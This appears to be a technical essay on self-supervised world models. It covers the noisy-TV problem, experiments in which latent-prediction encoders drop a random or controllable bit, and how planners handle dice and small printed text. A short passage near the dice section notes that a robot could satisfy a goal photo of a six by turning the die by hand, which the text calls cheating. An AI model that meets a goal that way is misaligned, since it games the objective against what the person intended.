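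Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training. Prediction error from randomness never goes away. For the coin recorded as +1 or −1, the squared error is still 1 on the thousandth toss, so an agent rewarded for this error can keep collecting reward forever by watching coin tosses. In a small example in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), an agent with a strong enough curiosity reward settled on watching television instead of collecting the real reward.

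The usual remedy separates errors that more experience can reduce from those it can't. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has learned all it can, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. For the coin, the current and remaining errors are both 1, so the reward is zero. In a grid world with both learnable and random cells, this agent learned faster and ended with a more accurate world model than an agent rewarded for raw error.

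Latent prediction offers another solution. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) points out that training a model to give neighbouring frames similar latents also pulls the television's random images toward a single average latent. The world model can then predict the television easily, so a curious agent has no reason to keep watching it. This loss of detail, which LeCun also wants from a JEPA, is clearly useful here.

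The noisy television example shows that agents shouldn't seek unpredictability for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that unpredictable things are irrelevant. Suppose the television shows a lottery draw and the agent holds a ticket. Watching doesn't make the next draw easier to predict, so Bhaskara and Wang's reward for watching would still be close to zero. But the agent needs the numbers to know whether it has won.

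### How the designers knew what to ignore

In all of these experiments, the researchers had decided what was irrelevant before training began. Zhang and colleagues played video clips behind moving bodies, and the clips could not affect how the bodies moved. Toso and colleagues changed the maze's colours but not its walls or how the agent moved. Burda and colleagues put the reward in a distant room, and the television showed nothing of value.

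Van Assel and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, writing that in self-supervised learning "one knows what is uninformative and should be disregarded", and that the designer builds that knowledge into the alterations. They also acknowledge that the irrelevant components are typically unknown in real applications. Pendharkar notes the same limit in the work of Toso and colleagues. Their distractors are both exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions don't change them, and irrelevant, whereas he studies exogenous features that affect the reward.

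## A random signal that decides the reward, in a controlled experiment

A television playing behind a robot arm is both unpredictable and unimportant, so if an encoder drops it, we can't easily tell which property is responsible. Pendharkar separated the two with a signal that is unpredictable but important. A single visible bit changes at random and determines which action earns a reward, much as a traffic light determines whether a driver should go. Models trained only to predict latents lost the bit, while models that also learned from the reward kept it. But the models trained only to predict latents also lost a perfectly predictable bit, which complicates the explanation that unpredictability caused the loss.

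### One bit in the corner of an image

The main environment produces greyscale images of 12 by 12 pixels. In the background, four overlapping striped patterns shift by a fixed amount at every step, so the current background determines the next one. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner shows the bit. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 and receives a reward of 1 if its action equals the current bit, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows the bit can earn the reward every time, while one that guesses a random bit earns it half the time.

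Pendharkar independently varied whether the agent's action could control the bit (controllable or exogenous) and whether the bit determined the reward (relevant or irrelevant). The exogenous, irrelevant bit corresponds to the television, and the exogenous, relevant bit to the traffic light.

A separate setting, p, controls how predictable an exogenous bit is. It gives the probability that the bit keeps its value at the next step. At p = 0.5 every step is a new coin toss, and at p = 1 the bit never changes. If a latent records the bit as +1 or −1, the best guess for the next value is the current value times (2p − 1), and the average squared error is

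1 − (2p − 1)²

The error falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to zero at p = 1. The bit determines the reward in the same way at every setting, so a change in what the encoder keeps cannot come from a change in the bit's relevance to the reward. The main results all use p = 0.5.

Every model has the same encoder design and learns from 20,000 transitions, with three training runs per condition. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as in V-JEPA 2, and a VICReg-style term keeps the latents varied. The earlier coin calculation couldn't determine whether training with targets of this kind would discard a random detail, so Pendharkar's experiment addresses that question.

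### Which models kept the bit

Linear probes then tried to read the bit from the frozen latents. An accuracy of 0.50 is chance:

| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant | Exogenous, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, given the actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
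| Latent prediction, with reward grounding | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Plain latent prediction lost the exogenous, relevant bit. In the main comparison, its accuracy was 0.51. A second method, which can also detect information that a linear probe misses, estimated that the latent held 0.00 nats of information about the bit. Reconstruction and reward grounding both reached about 0.69 nats (ln 2), which is the full bit.

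The task was easy for reconstruction because the patch covers 9 of the 144 pixels and the latent has 128 numbers, nearly enough to copy the whole picture. Reconstruction's perfect score here doesn't mean that a reconstruction model would keep a small indicator light in real video, where a changing background can take up the latent's capacity.

Reward grounding, which also trains the latent to predict reward, kept the bit when the bit decided the reward and dropped it otherwise. Bisimulation would also require this, since the same action earns different rewards in two images that differ only in a relevant bit.

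The effect required few reward labels. The probe's accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1 percent of the transitions (200 labels), 0.77 with 2 percent (400) and 1.00 with 5 percent (1,000). Pendharkar counts a feature as retained if accuracy is at least 0.75, and so concludes that 2 percent is enough. But at 0.77 the probe still gets the bit wrong nearly one time in four, so 5 percent is a safer estimate.

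Pendharkar also tested inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action from the latents before and after it. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) had proposed this to prevent collapse and keep what an agent can control. When the actions were random, accuracy on the exogenous, relevant bit stayed at 0.52. When the training data came from an agent that usually chose the right action, accuracy rose to 1.00, because the bit now helped to identify the action. Pendharkar doesn't count this as a success for learning without rewards, since the actions already reveal the answer. The result does suggest that an encoder could learn more about traffic lights from recordings of skilled drivers, who stop at red lights, than from recordings of random driving.

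### Effective rank and latent size

A collapsed encoder would lose the bit along with everything else. To rule this out, Pendharkar measured the latent's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which latents vary. If pᵢ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 40 when the variation is spread equally over 40 directions, and 1 when it all lies along one direction. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The models that lost the bit in the main environment had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so they had not collapsed.

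Pendharkar calls these latents rich, which is a stronger claim than the measure supports. Two numbers describe the position of one moving striped pattern, so eight describe the whole background. A latent with an effective rank of 40 varies in many directions, but it doesn't necessarily hold 40 separate facts. It presumably holds many different functions of those eight numbers, like the h² that filled a spare number in the earlier example.

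A lack of space doesn't explain the loss either. When Pendharkar increased the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024, accuracy for plain latent prediction rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. In the simplest version of the coin calculation, adding a spare number to the latent was enough to encode the coin at half strength, and a linear probe would have read it perfectly. That didn't happen here, even with seven latent numbers for every pixel, probably because further functions of the background kept filling the space. Accuracy with reward grounding stayed at 1.00 up to 512 numbers and fell to 0.91 at 1,024, which Pendharkar attributes to too little training for a latent that large.

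A second environment, a small grid world with a drifting texture and a marker for the agent, gave less clear results. Plain latent prediction again scored 0.51 and reward grounding 1.00. But latent prediction with actions averaged 0.61, and its latents held an estimated 0.16 nats of information about the bit, nearly a quarter of the maximum. Pendharkar suggests that in some runs the random actions happened to carry information about the bit. That seems unlikely to explain the result, because the chance correlation between two independent random sequences of 20,000 steps is typically below 0.01. Training may instead have failed, in some runs, to erase a trace of the bit that the latents already held.

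The effective rank in the grid world was only about 3, below the threshold of 5 that Pendharkar had set for calling a loss selective. But reconstruction kept the bit perfectly at an effective rank of 3.30, so the low rank is probably due to the simple images rather than collapse.

### The predictability setting

If plain latent prediction loses the bit because the bit is unpredictable, then making the bit more predictable should restore it. Pendharkar checked this in a third environment, with 32-by-32-pixel images. Plain latent prediction reached an accuracy of 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was random. Reconstruction scored 1.00 in both cases.

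This is the most direct evidence that predictability matters, but it is weaker than the rest of the study. The 0.61 has a standard deviation of 0.13 over three runs, so at least one run probably kept a good part of the signal. In the test of latent sizes, the same environment with a random bit gave 0.52. The perfect score is also hard to interpret, because if the unchanging bit had the same value in all the data, a probe could score 1.00 by always giving the same answer, whatever the latent contained. Pendharkar doesn't specify whether the value differed between episodes. If it did, the result matches Sobal and colleagues' finding that JEPAs readily keep backgrounds that stay fixed within a video.

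Pendharkar gives figures only for the two extremes, though most real signals fall between them. Suppose a camera records a light ten times a second and the light has a 1 percent chance of changing at each frame. The light then keeps its colour for ten seconds on average, and p is 0.99. The best guess has an average error of 0.04, compared with 1 for Pendharkar's random bit, so the pressure to drop the light is much weaker. Recording less often would increase that pressure. *Predictive Closure* says more generally that an encoder may keep a feature at one time step and omit it at a longer one, because the feature changes more between frames.

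### A predictable bit that training also lost

In the full results, plain latent prediction and latent prediction with actions both scored 0.51 on the controllable, relevant bit. This contradicts Pendharkar's introduction, which describes that bit as the trivial case that every objective keeps.

Plain latent prediction fails because the agent's random actions flip the bit and the predictor doesn't receive those actions, so it can't predict the flips. When the predictor does receive them, and action 1 flips the bit while action 0 leaves it alone, the current bit and the action together determine the next bit exactly. The next bit's conditional entropy is then zero, so unpredictability cannot explain why the bit disappeared in this case.

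The prediction error shows what is missing. For a bit recorded as +1 or −1, the lowest possible average error is:

| Bit | Error if the latent omits it | Error if the latent records it |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous and random | 0 | 1 |
| Controllable, actions not supplied | 0 | 1 |
| Controllable, actions supplied | 0 | 0 |

As with the coin and the gripper's height, recording the bit never lowers the prediction term. An encoder can therefore collapse on a single bit while still representing everything else.

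That leaves the anti-collapse term, which only requires latents to vary. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that terms such as VICReg don't depend on which action led to each latent, so an encoder can satisfy them without representing the effects of actions at all if the images are diverse. Pendharkar's moving stripes provide plenty of diversity.

The context encoder also doesn't benefit from the bit unless the target already contains it. Qiao and colleagues measure the value of keeping information by how much it reduces the error in predicting the target latent. Here the target comes from a copy of the same encoder. Once the copy has lost the bit, the bit no longer improves any prediction, so nothing in training restores it.

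The way the action works may make the loss more likely. The next bit depends on both the current bit and a random action, and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. Until the predictor combines them, the controllable bit is as hard to predict as a coin flip. Qiao and colleagues likewise argue that effects that depend on state and action together give training a weaker signal than visual features that persist.

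This difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because predicting the reward also requires combining the action with the bit: the reward is 1 when they agree. In the main comparison, reward grounding still kept the relevant bits every time. The reward is a fixed number that the encoder can't alter, so a model that ignores the bit keeps making errors when it predicts the reward. It makes no errors in predicting its own latents if it ignores the bit in both context and target.

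Pendharkar's conclusion that latent prediction is unsafe for the random bit still holds, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from randomness. The controllable bit, which has no randomness given the action, did just as badly. This makes the practical problem larger, because a designer might accept the risk of latent prediction when the important signals are predictable, but predictability alone doesn't prevent their loss.

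The loss of a controllable bit isn't inevitable in theory. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, analyse a version of the objective that rewards an accurate probability distribution for the next latent and also rewards latents with high entropy. They prove that, if training reaches the best possible solution, then

I(z_t ; z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = I(s_t ; s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where z is the latent, s is the true state and a is the action. In words, the previous latent and the action reveal as much about the next latent as the previous state and the action reveal about the next state. Their theorem concerns continuous states, but the bits illustrate it well enough. A controllable bit contributes one bit to the right-hand side, so an ideal model could not simply discard it. A random exogenous bit contributes nothing, so this condition gives no reason to keep it. Pendharkar's models,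 with a squared error, an approximate anti-collapse term and 4,000 training steps, need not come near that ideal.

### Controlled objects that disappear from the latent

Similar losses occur in games that are less artificial than a flickering patch. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained LeWorldModel on a deterministic version of Pong in which the agent controls both bats. Six numbers describe the positions and the score, and the latent has 192, so there was ample room. They used a large nonlinear probe, which makes it less likely that a feature was present but hidden from the probe. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average:

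| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Trained on prediction loss alone | 1.260 | 1.001 | 0.930 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

With its default settings, the model kept the slowly changing score but lost the ball and the bats, even though it received the actions that move the bats. The untrained encoder had carried a good deal of information about the ball and the bats, so training removed it. Pendharkar's results can't show this removal because they include no untrained encoder.

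Karmann and colleagues also followed the process in a jumping-dinosaur game. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by 20,000 steps and did not fall again. Nothing in the training loss indicated a problem.

Tuning largely solved the problem in Pong but not in the dinosaur game, where the tuned model's error was still 0.751 for the dinosaur and 0.990 for the cactus it has to jump over. Stopping the gradient through the target, so that training could not directly simplify it, lowered the average error from 0.658 to 0.171 in Pong but raised it from 0.394 to 0.645 in the dinosaur game. How a model obtains its targets evidently matters, but stopping the gradient doesn't reliably preserve a feature.

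In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found a comparable failure in a task where the agent has to steer a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around on its own. In LeWorldModel's latent space, the distance between two images had a correlation of 0.40 with how far the white ball had moved between them, but −0.0008 with how far the red ball had moved. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder "lazy" rather than collapsed, because its latents vary widely but leave out something the task needs. A correlation of distances doesn't prove that the red ball is absent from the latent, but a planner that minimises latent distance has almost no guidance about where to put it.

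These features were the bats, the dinosaur and the red ball, which the agent moved. None of them was random in the way Pendharkar's bit was.

### A random light that helps predict something

*Predictive Closure*, a reply to Pendharkar by Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, explains his result by two quantities that training pushes down. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the represented features' next values even if the model knew the whole current image. The second is the information about those next values that the image contains but the latent leaves out. Recording Pendharkar's random bit in the latent adds a full bit to the first quantity. It doesn't reduce the second, because nothing else in the picture depends on that bit.

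The reply's own experiment changes that last condition. Each image contains two photographs and a small light that turns red or green at random. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability q, the light's color determines which one is replaced, and otherwise the choice is random. The light is equally unpredictable at every value of q, but at q = 1 its color always shows which photograph will stay. The probe's accuracy rose with q, which supports the exception for features that predict others. The rise was weaker when the anti-collapse term had more weight. The latent had only three numbers, so encoding one feature left less room for the others.

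This exception depends on consequences that are visible in the image. In Pendharkar's main environment, the reward is a number outside the image, so the next frame looks the same whether or not the agent chose correctly. If a correct choice had switched on a lamp, the current bit and the action together would have predicted the lamp, and keeping the bit would have helped a model that represented the lamp to predict it. Keeping track of a machine's warning light may not help prediction in this way if the recordings never show what happens to people who ignore it.

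Competition can also remove a feature that is easy to predict. In another experiment from the reply, four photographs form two pairs, and a photograph in one position can be copied to the other position of its pair in the next frame. As the chance of one of these copies rose from 0.60 to 1, that pair became easier to read from the latent and the other pair became harder to read, although the other pair had not changed. An indicator could therefore disappear from a latent because an engineer added an unrelated, highly predictable display to the scene.

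The theory behind the reply suggests that supplying actions should favor features the agent affects. Levy and colleagues haven't tested this with real actions, and the evidence from Pendharkar's controllable bit and from Pong is discouraging. Their theory describes an ideally trained encoder, so even if it is right about the optimum, it may not predict what a particular training run keeps.

### From toy images to pretrained encoders

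Pendharkar notes that the experiments use tiny synthetic images, one hidden bit at a time and three runs per condition. They show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in natural video. They also measure what a probe can read from the latent, not how well an agent performs, though an agent that relied entirely on a latent without the random bit could do no better than guessing.

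The largest gap is that the experiments include no pretrained model. Pendharkar proposes a test on V-JEPA 2's robot version or on DINO-WM, and suggests that a small adapter trained with a few rewards might be enough to repair a frozen encoder. That would work only if the frozen latent still contains the signal, whereas in the experiments the reward could shape the encoder itself. The reply, which appeared four months later, also leaves large systems trained on natural video to future work.

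The result could be different with V-JEPA 2. Its encoder learned from hidden patches, so a light that changes randomly over time may still have been predictable from its visible half or its reflection. Many signals in ordinary video also have visible consequences. On the other hand, natural video contains far more predictable material than four moving stripes, and a small light would have to compete with it.

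## Dice rolls in games and plans

A die roll in a board game is much like Pendharkar's random bit. It is unpredictable, but it determines which moves are legal and often which one is best. Dice also raise two problems that the bit didn't. A planner has to compare actions whose results depend on a roll that hasn't happened yet, and a person who gives a robot a photo of a die showing six may or may not care which number the die shows.

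### What a roll is worth

Suppose someone throws a fair die, and an agent then presses one of six numbered buttons. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the button matches the roll and 0 otherwise. An agent whose latent keeps the roll presses the right button and gets 1 every round. If the latent has dropped the roll, the agent can only guess, and its average reward is 1/6 whichever button it presses.

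In this game, the gap of 5/6 comes from losing log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An agent that lacks H bits about equally likely faces has 2^H faces to choose from and earns 2^(−H) on average, or 1/6 for 2.58 bits. A latent that records only whether the roll is odd or even leaves 1.58 bits missing, so the agent earns 1/3.

In general, the number of bits doesn't determine the payoff. A latent that records only whether the roll is a six holds 0.65 bits, less than the one bit for odd or even, but an agent using it also earns 1/3 on average. The agent wins whenever the roll is a six and one time in five otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3. If a match paid 1,000 instead of 1, omitting the roll from the latent would reduce the expected payoff by a thousand times as much, but the latent would still be missing the same 2.58 bits. LeCun's criteria measure only bits, so they don't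 distinguish between the two games.

What matters is whether the agent can choose after learning the roll. If r(d, a) is the payoff for roll d and button a, then

choosing with the roll: average over d of [best a for that d] = 1

choosing without it: best a for [average over d] = 1/6

An agent can use a dice roll to choose its move even if its latent state omits the roll, as long as it gets the roll from elsewhere. The backgammon program in *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) works this way. Backgammon players throw two dice each turn, which gives 21 distinct rolls. Strehl's network scores positions only before a roll, so it needs no encoding of the dice. In the later phase of training, the target score for a position is the average, over all 21 rolls, of the best score each roll makes possible. During play, the program receives the actual roll from outside the network, lists the legal moves and picks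 the one that leads to the best-scoring position. It looks no further ahead, but it beat two leading open-source programs that were searching a turn ahead.

The omission does no harm in backgammon because a roll matters only until the player moves. After that, the board shows its effects. But a robot that plans entirely from camera latents has no separate source for the roll, so its latent has to contain the roll from the throw until the move.

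### A code for chance

Planning several turns ahead also involves rolls that nobody has made yet. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced Stochastic MuZero to handle them. Its predecessor, MuZero, learned a model of a game and searched for good moves inside it, but it could predict only one result for each move. Stochastic MuZero splits each turn into two steps:

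1. From the current latent and the player's move, a network computes the "afterstate", which represents the position after the move but before the dice. Nothing in this step is random.
2. From the afterstate, another network estimates the probability of each of 32 chance codes. Given the afterstate and one code, the model then computes the next latent.

The codes have no preset meaning. During training, an encoder assigns a code to what happened next, and the model learns how likely each code is from each afterstate. The model also has to predict the value of the resulting position and the moves worth considering there. Those predictions would be less accurate if one code covered both a double six and a two-one, so training favors codes that preserve the roll. Stochastic MuZero therefore doesn't show that latent prediction alone would preserve it. The chance code has the same role as LeCun's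 variable z for the fork in the road, with a learned probability for each branch.

In DeepMind's *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022), the search picks the highest-scoring option on the player's turn, but when chance decides, it draws a code at random according to the predicted probabilities. Over many simulations, a move's score becomes an average over good and bad rolls. The program ran 1,600 simulations per move in backgammon and 100 in the puzzle game 2048, where a new tile appears at random after each move.

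Schrittwieser (2022) reported in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the model used 21 of its 32 codes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls. In Go, which involves no chance, it used one code. The program also outperformed GNU Backgammon set to examine several million positions per move. GNU Backgammon is one of the open-source programs that Strehl later used for comparison.

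That comparison makes Stochastic MuZero look more efficient than it may be. GNU Backgammon's networks have only about 30,000 weights each, so scoring a position takes very little computation, and Strehl points out that the 2022 evaluation didn't fully account for running time. The results in the game 2048 are better evidence for the value of representing chance, because Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed ordinary MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, a 2022 thesis, puts Stochastic MuZero's average score at about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning programs. Schrittwieser notes that the best earlier programs had relied on a simulator of the game, whereas Stochastic MuZero learned its own model.

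### Later planners

Researchers still use this kind of search. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), for example, describes a version that alternates between the player's choices and chance. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) extends discrete codes to continuous control, using one code for a sequence of actions and further codes for the likely next states and returns.

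In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) avoided learned latents. They gave a language model the written rules of a game and records of five matches, and had it write the game as a Python program. Chance is a separate player in that program, with known probabilities for each roll or card. The roll is an explicit variable, so it can't be lost in encoding. The language model produced correct programs for all five games without hidden information, including backgammon. A planner using these programs did about as well as one using the true rules, and it beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

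The method needs written rules, which a household robot doesn't have for a kitchen. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces to future work.

Some JEPA world models can now represent several futures too. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) samples possible outcomes before it plans, but its predictions become nearly certain for things it has seen recently. A model should treat a die the same way, considering several outcomes before the roll and becoming nearly certain of the result after seeing it.

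### Planning on the average roll

Averaging blurred LeCun's early video predictions, and it also affects a model that predicts a single latent. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) emphasises that the average may correspond to no possible future. With a die, the average can also make a throw look better than it is.

Suppose the latent has six numbers for the face, with a 1 for the face on top and 0 for the others, so that a six is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Before a throw, the average prediction is 1/6 in every place. Its squared distance from a six is

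5 × (1/6)² + (5/6)² = 5/6

But the die will never show that average. It will show a six with distance 0 one time in six, and another face with distance 2 the rest of the time, so the true average distance is 5/3. The missing 5/6 is the variance of the outcome. For any distribution of latents,

average of ‖z − z_g‖² = ‖average z − z_g‖² + total variance of z

*VJEPA* uses this identity to show that planning on the average is safe when the planner minimizes a squared distance and the variance is the same for every action. Leaving the variance out then doesn't change which action looks best. But the variance differs between throwing a die, which adds a lot, and setting it down by hand, which adds almost none.

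Let the latent also record the die's position in units of 10 centimetres, and let the goal be a six on a marked spot. A robot can throw the die so that it stops exactly on the spot, or set it down with the six on top but 10 centimetres away:

| Plan | Distance from the average prediction | True average distance | Chance of a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the die onto the spot | 5/6 | 5/3 | 1/6 |
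| Set it down, six on top, 10 cm away | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner that uses only the average prediction discards the separate outcomes of a die roll. The latent state kept the die's face here, so the mistake comes entirely from how the planner handles chance. Huang (2026) reports in *MDN-VJEPA* that planners made substantially better decisions in branching situations when they kept the separate futures and their probabilities. Huang also notes that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses all its futures or only their average.

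### Planning on good luck

A planner can model every outcome of a die roll correctly and still plan badly if it treats the roll as its own move and picks the best outcome. Suppose a bet costs 1 and returns 3 if the die shows a six. The bet loses half a unit on average, since 3 × 1/6 − 1 = −1/2, but this planner would calculate a gain of 2. Stochastic MuZero avoids this error by sampling chance outcomes according to their probabilities.

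A planner that works from samples can make the same error less obviously. The planning algorithm in *VJEPA* draws many candidate action sequences, samples one random future for each, and carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. If ten of the candidates include the bet, the chance that at least one of them gets a sampled six is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. The algorithm may then choose the bet because of a six that occurred only in a sample. Averaging the cost of each sequence over many sampled futures fixes this, and *VJEPA* describes such averaging just before the algorithm.

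Agents that learn from records of past behaviour can make the error without search. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies methods such as Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the action in a record from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, a user asks for a high reward, and the model outputs the actions that usually preceded one. This makes sense if nothing in the environment is random, because actions that worked once will work again. If chance plays a part, the records with high rewards include bad decisions that succeeded by luck.

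Their simplest test has three actions, which the records contain equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the other never pays exactly 1. Among the records with a reward of 1, two thirds therefore show the safe action and one third show the first gamble. An agent that is asked for 1 and copies these proportions earns

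2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

Selecting records by their reward removes every case in which the gamble lost, so the gamble looks exactly as good as the safe action in the records that remain. Adding more records of the same kind can't correct this. In the experiment, Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02, no matter how high a reward the researchers requested. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action, averaged the full 1.0.

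Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, also scored 1.0. It sorts the records into groups that depend on what the agent did but not on how chance turned out, then labels each record with its group's average reward. If the groups match the three actions, the first gamble is labeled −2.5 even when it won, so requesting a reward of 1 leads only to the safe action. In a simplified version of 2048, Decision Transformer won about 60 percent of games and ESPER about 80 percent. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, didn't improve Decision Transformer.

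They also proved which goals an agent trained this way can reach reliably. Learning that the goal will be reached must not change the probability of any next state, given what has happened so far and what the agent does:

p(next state | history, action) = p(next state | history, action, goal reached)

Rolling a six with a fair die fails this test because its probability is 1/6 before the throw but 1 among the records that ended with a six. Paster and colleagues warn that final states often fail the test in random environments. A goal image shows a final state, but their experiments used rewards as goals, not images.

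### What a photograph of a six means

Suppose a person gives a robot a photo of a die showing a six on a table as its goal. A photographer preparing a rulebook may want the die to show a six. A player who can't reach the table may only want the robot to roll the die. In that case any result will do, and the photo shows a six only because some face had to be on top.

If the photo also shows a playing piece six squares from the start, the person may want the robot to take a turn, which means throwing the die and moving the piece by whatever number comes up. The right result then depends on the roll. Suppose the die lands on two and the robot can also turn it by hand:

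| What the person wants | What the robot should do next | If the latent keeps the face | If the latent drops the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six on top | Turn the die to six | Turns the die to six | Leaves the two |
| Any finished roll | Nothing | Turns the die to six | Leaves the two |
| A turn by the rules | Move the piece two squares | Turns the die to six and moves the piece six squares | Leaves the two and moves the piece six squares |

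No single latent suits both the photographer and the player who wants a throw. Leaving the die's face out of the latent ruined the button game, but it is exactly right for the player who wants a throw. The planning objective, as Cui and colleagues write it, doesn't determine which latent to use, because it doesn't specify which differences from the photo count.

When the goal is to take a turn by the rules, both latents fail because the photo doesn't show the correct result. The number of squares moved has to match the roll, and a small distance to one photo doesn't show whether it does. The person would have to state the rule or supply more examples.

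A player may also want to roll a six fairly. The photo then shows the result the player hopes for, but the robot can't reliably produce it by throwing the die. The plan that is certain to match the photo is to turn the die by hand, which is cheating.

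## Written text on labels, screens and signs

Nearly every milk carton has an expiry date on it. If a thumb covers the date, anyone can guess that it is there and roughly how large the print is, but not which day it names, and a person needs to know the day to decide whether to keep the milk. The date is fixed once the dairy has printed it, so a model that sees it can predict that the next video frame will show the same one, but otherwise the model can only guess. Whether the date counts as unpredictable therefore depends on what the training method lets the model see.

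### How much of the picture a date takes up

If the carton holds long-life milk and every day of the coming year is equally likely to be the expiry date, the date carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits. For fresh milk with 30 equally likely dates, it carries about 4.9 bits. The decision depends only on whether the milk has expired, which carries about 0.47 bits if one carton in ten has expired.

Suppose a photograph of the fridge measures 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image encoders. A date 40 pixels wide and 10 tall would be barely legible, and it would cover 400 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.8 percent. 14 March and 24 March differ in only one digit, which covers about 0.14 percent of the picture. The uncompressed picture takes up 1.2 million bits, and the date's 8.5 bits are less than a thousandth of one percent of that.

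A loss on pixels weights the date on a milk carton by the area it covers, while LeCun's criteria weight it by how many bits of information it contains. Neither weight depends on whether getting the date wrong would lead somebody to drink sour milk.

Whether the milk has expired depends on the printed date and today's date. A camera in the fridge doesn't show today's date, but a robot can get it from a clock, much as Strehl's backgammon program gets the dice rolls from outside its network, so the latent only needs to supply the printed date.

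### What the context shows

Besides predicting hidden patches (masked prediction) or the next frame, an encoder can learn by crop matching. This method, the main one behind the DINO family of encoders, cuts two overlapping pieces out of a picture and trains the encoder to give them matching outputs. Depending on the training situation, the same date can be a pure guess or a certainty:

| Training situation | What the context shows | Uncertainty about the date |
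|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction, mask over the date | The carton around the date | 8.5 bits |
| Next-frame prediction, date in view | The same date one frame earlier | 0 bits |
| Next-frame prediction, carton turning round | The back of the carton | 8.5 bits |
| Crop matching, date in both crops | The date | 0 bits |
| Crop matching, date in the target crop only | The rest of the carton | 8.5 bits |

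If each crop has a 70 percent chance of including the date, both include it 49 percent of the time and exactly one does 42 percent of the time. Keeping the date therefore adds no error in about half of the pairs and some error in most of the others.

Masked prediction is less favorable to recording a date printed on a carton. I-JEPA, the still-image model from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, never shows the context any part of its four target blocks. Each block covers 17.5 percent of the picture on average. If the blocks landed independently and evenly, a small date would fall inside at least one of them about 54 percent of the time (1 − 0.825⁴). The predictor then has to guess the date, and a target latent that records it raises the loss. The rest of the time, no target covers the date, so reading it is of little use. The target encoder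 processes the whole picture before training picks out the target patches, so the latent of a patch elsewhere on the carton could also record the date, but the loss doesn't favor this over recording any other predictable content.

A block can also cut through a line of print. If it hides the third letter of a month that starts with "MA", only "MAR" and "MAY" are possible, which leaves at most one bit of uncertainty. Longer words are often even easier to predict, because a few visible letters can determine the rest. But the first digit of "14" doesn't help predict the second, so up to ten digits remain possible, or 3.3 bits. Masked prediction might therefore teach an encoder a good deal about common words but barely train it to keep numbers.

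*The JEPA Paradox in Language* studied a related problem with typed text. Its theory predicts that when several words could fill a gap, an encoder trained by latent prediction will merge their representations. A text version of I-JEPA, trained on 100,000 English sentences, became unstable at step 9,340. Because that model received typed words rather than pictures of words, it provides evidence about the pressure to merge alternatives but not about how well an image encoder recognizes written text.

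### Why a different mask doesn't help with small print

The shape of the mask affects how much a model can fill in without recognising anything. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained I-JEPA on photographs from 100 object categories using eight mask shapes that hid the same area. After training with four large blocks, a linear probe identified the right category for 64.3 percent of images, compared with 40.8 percent for scattered patches and 40.3 percent for thin horizontal strips. Their explanation is that a model can fill small or thin gaps by continuing the colours and edges around them, but must work out what the picture shows to fill a large one.

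This doesn't apply to small print. A digit 10 pixels tall fits inside one of their 16-pixel patches, so any mask that hides the patch hides the whole digit. Extending the white of the carton across the gap doesn't reveal the digit, whatever the shape of the mask.

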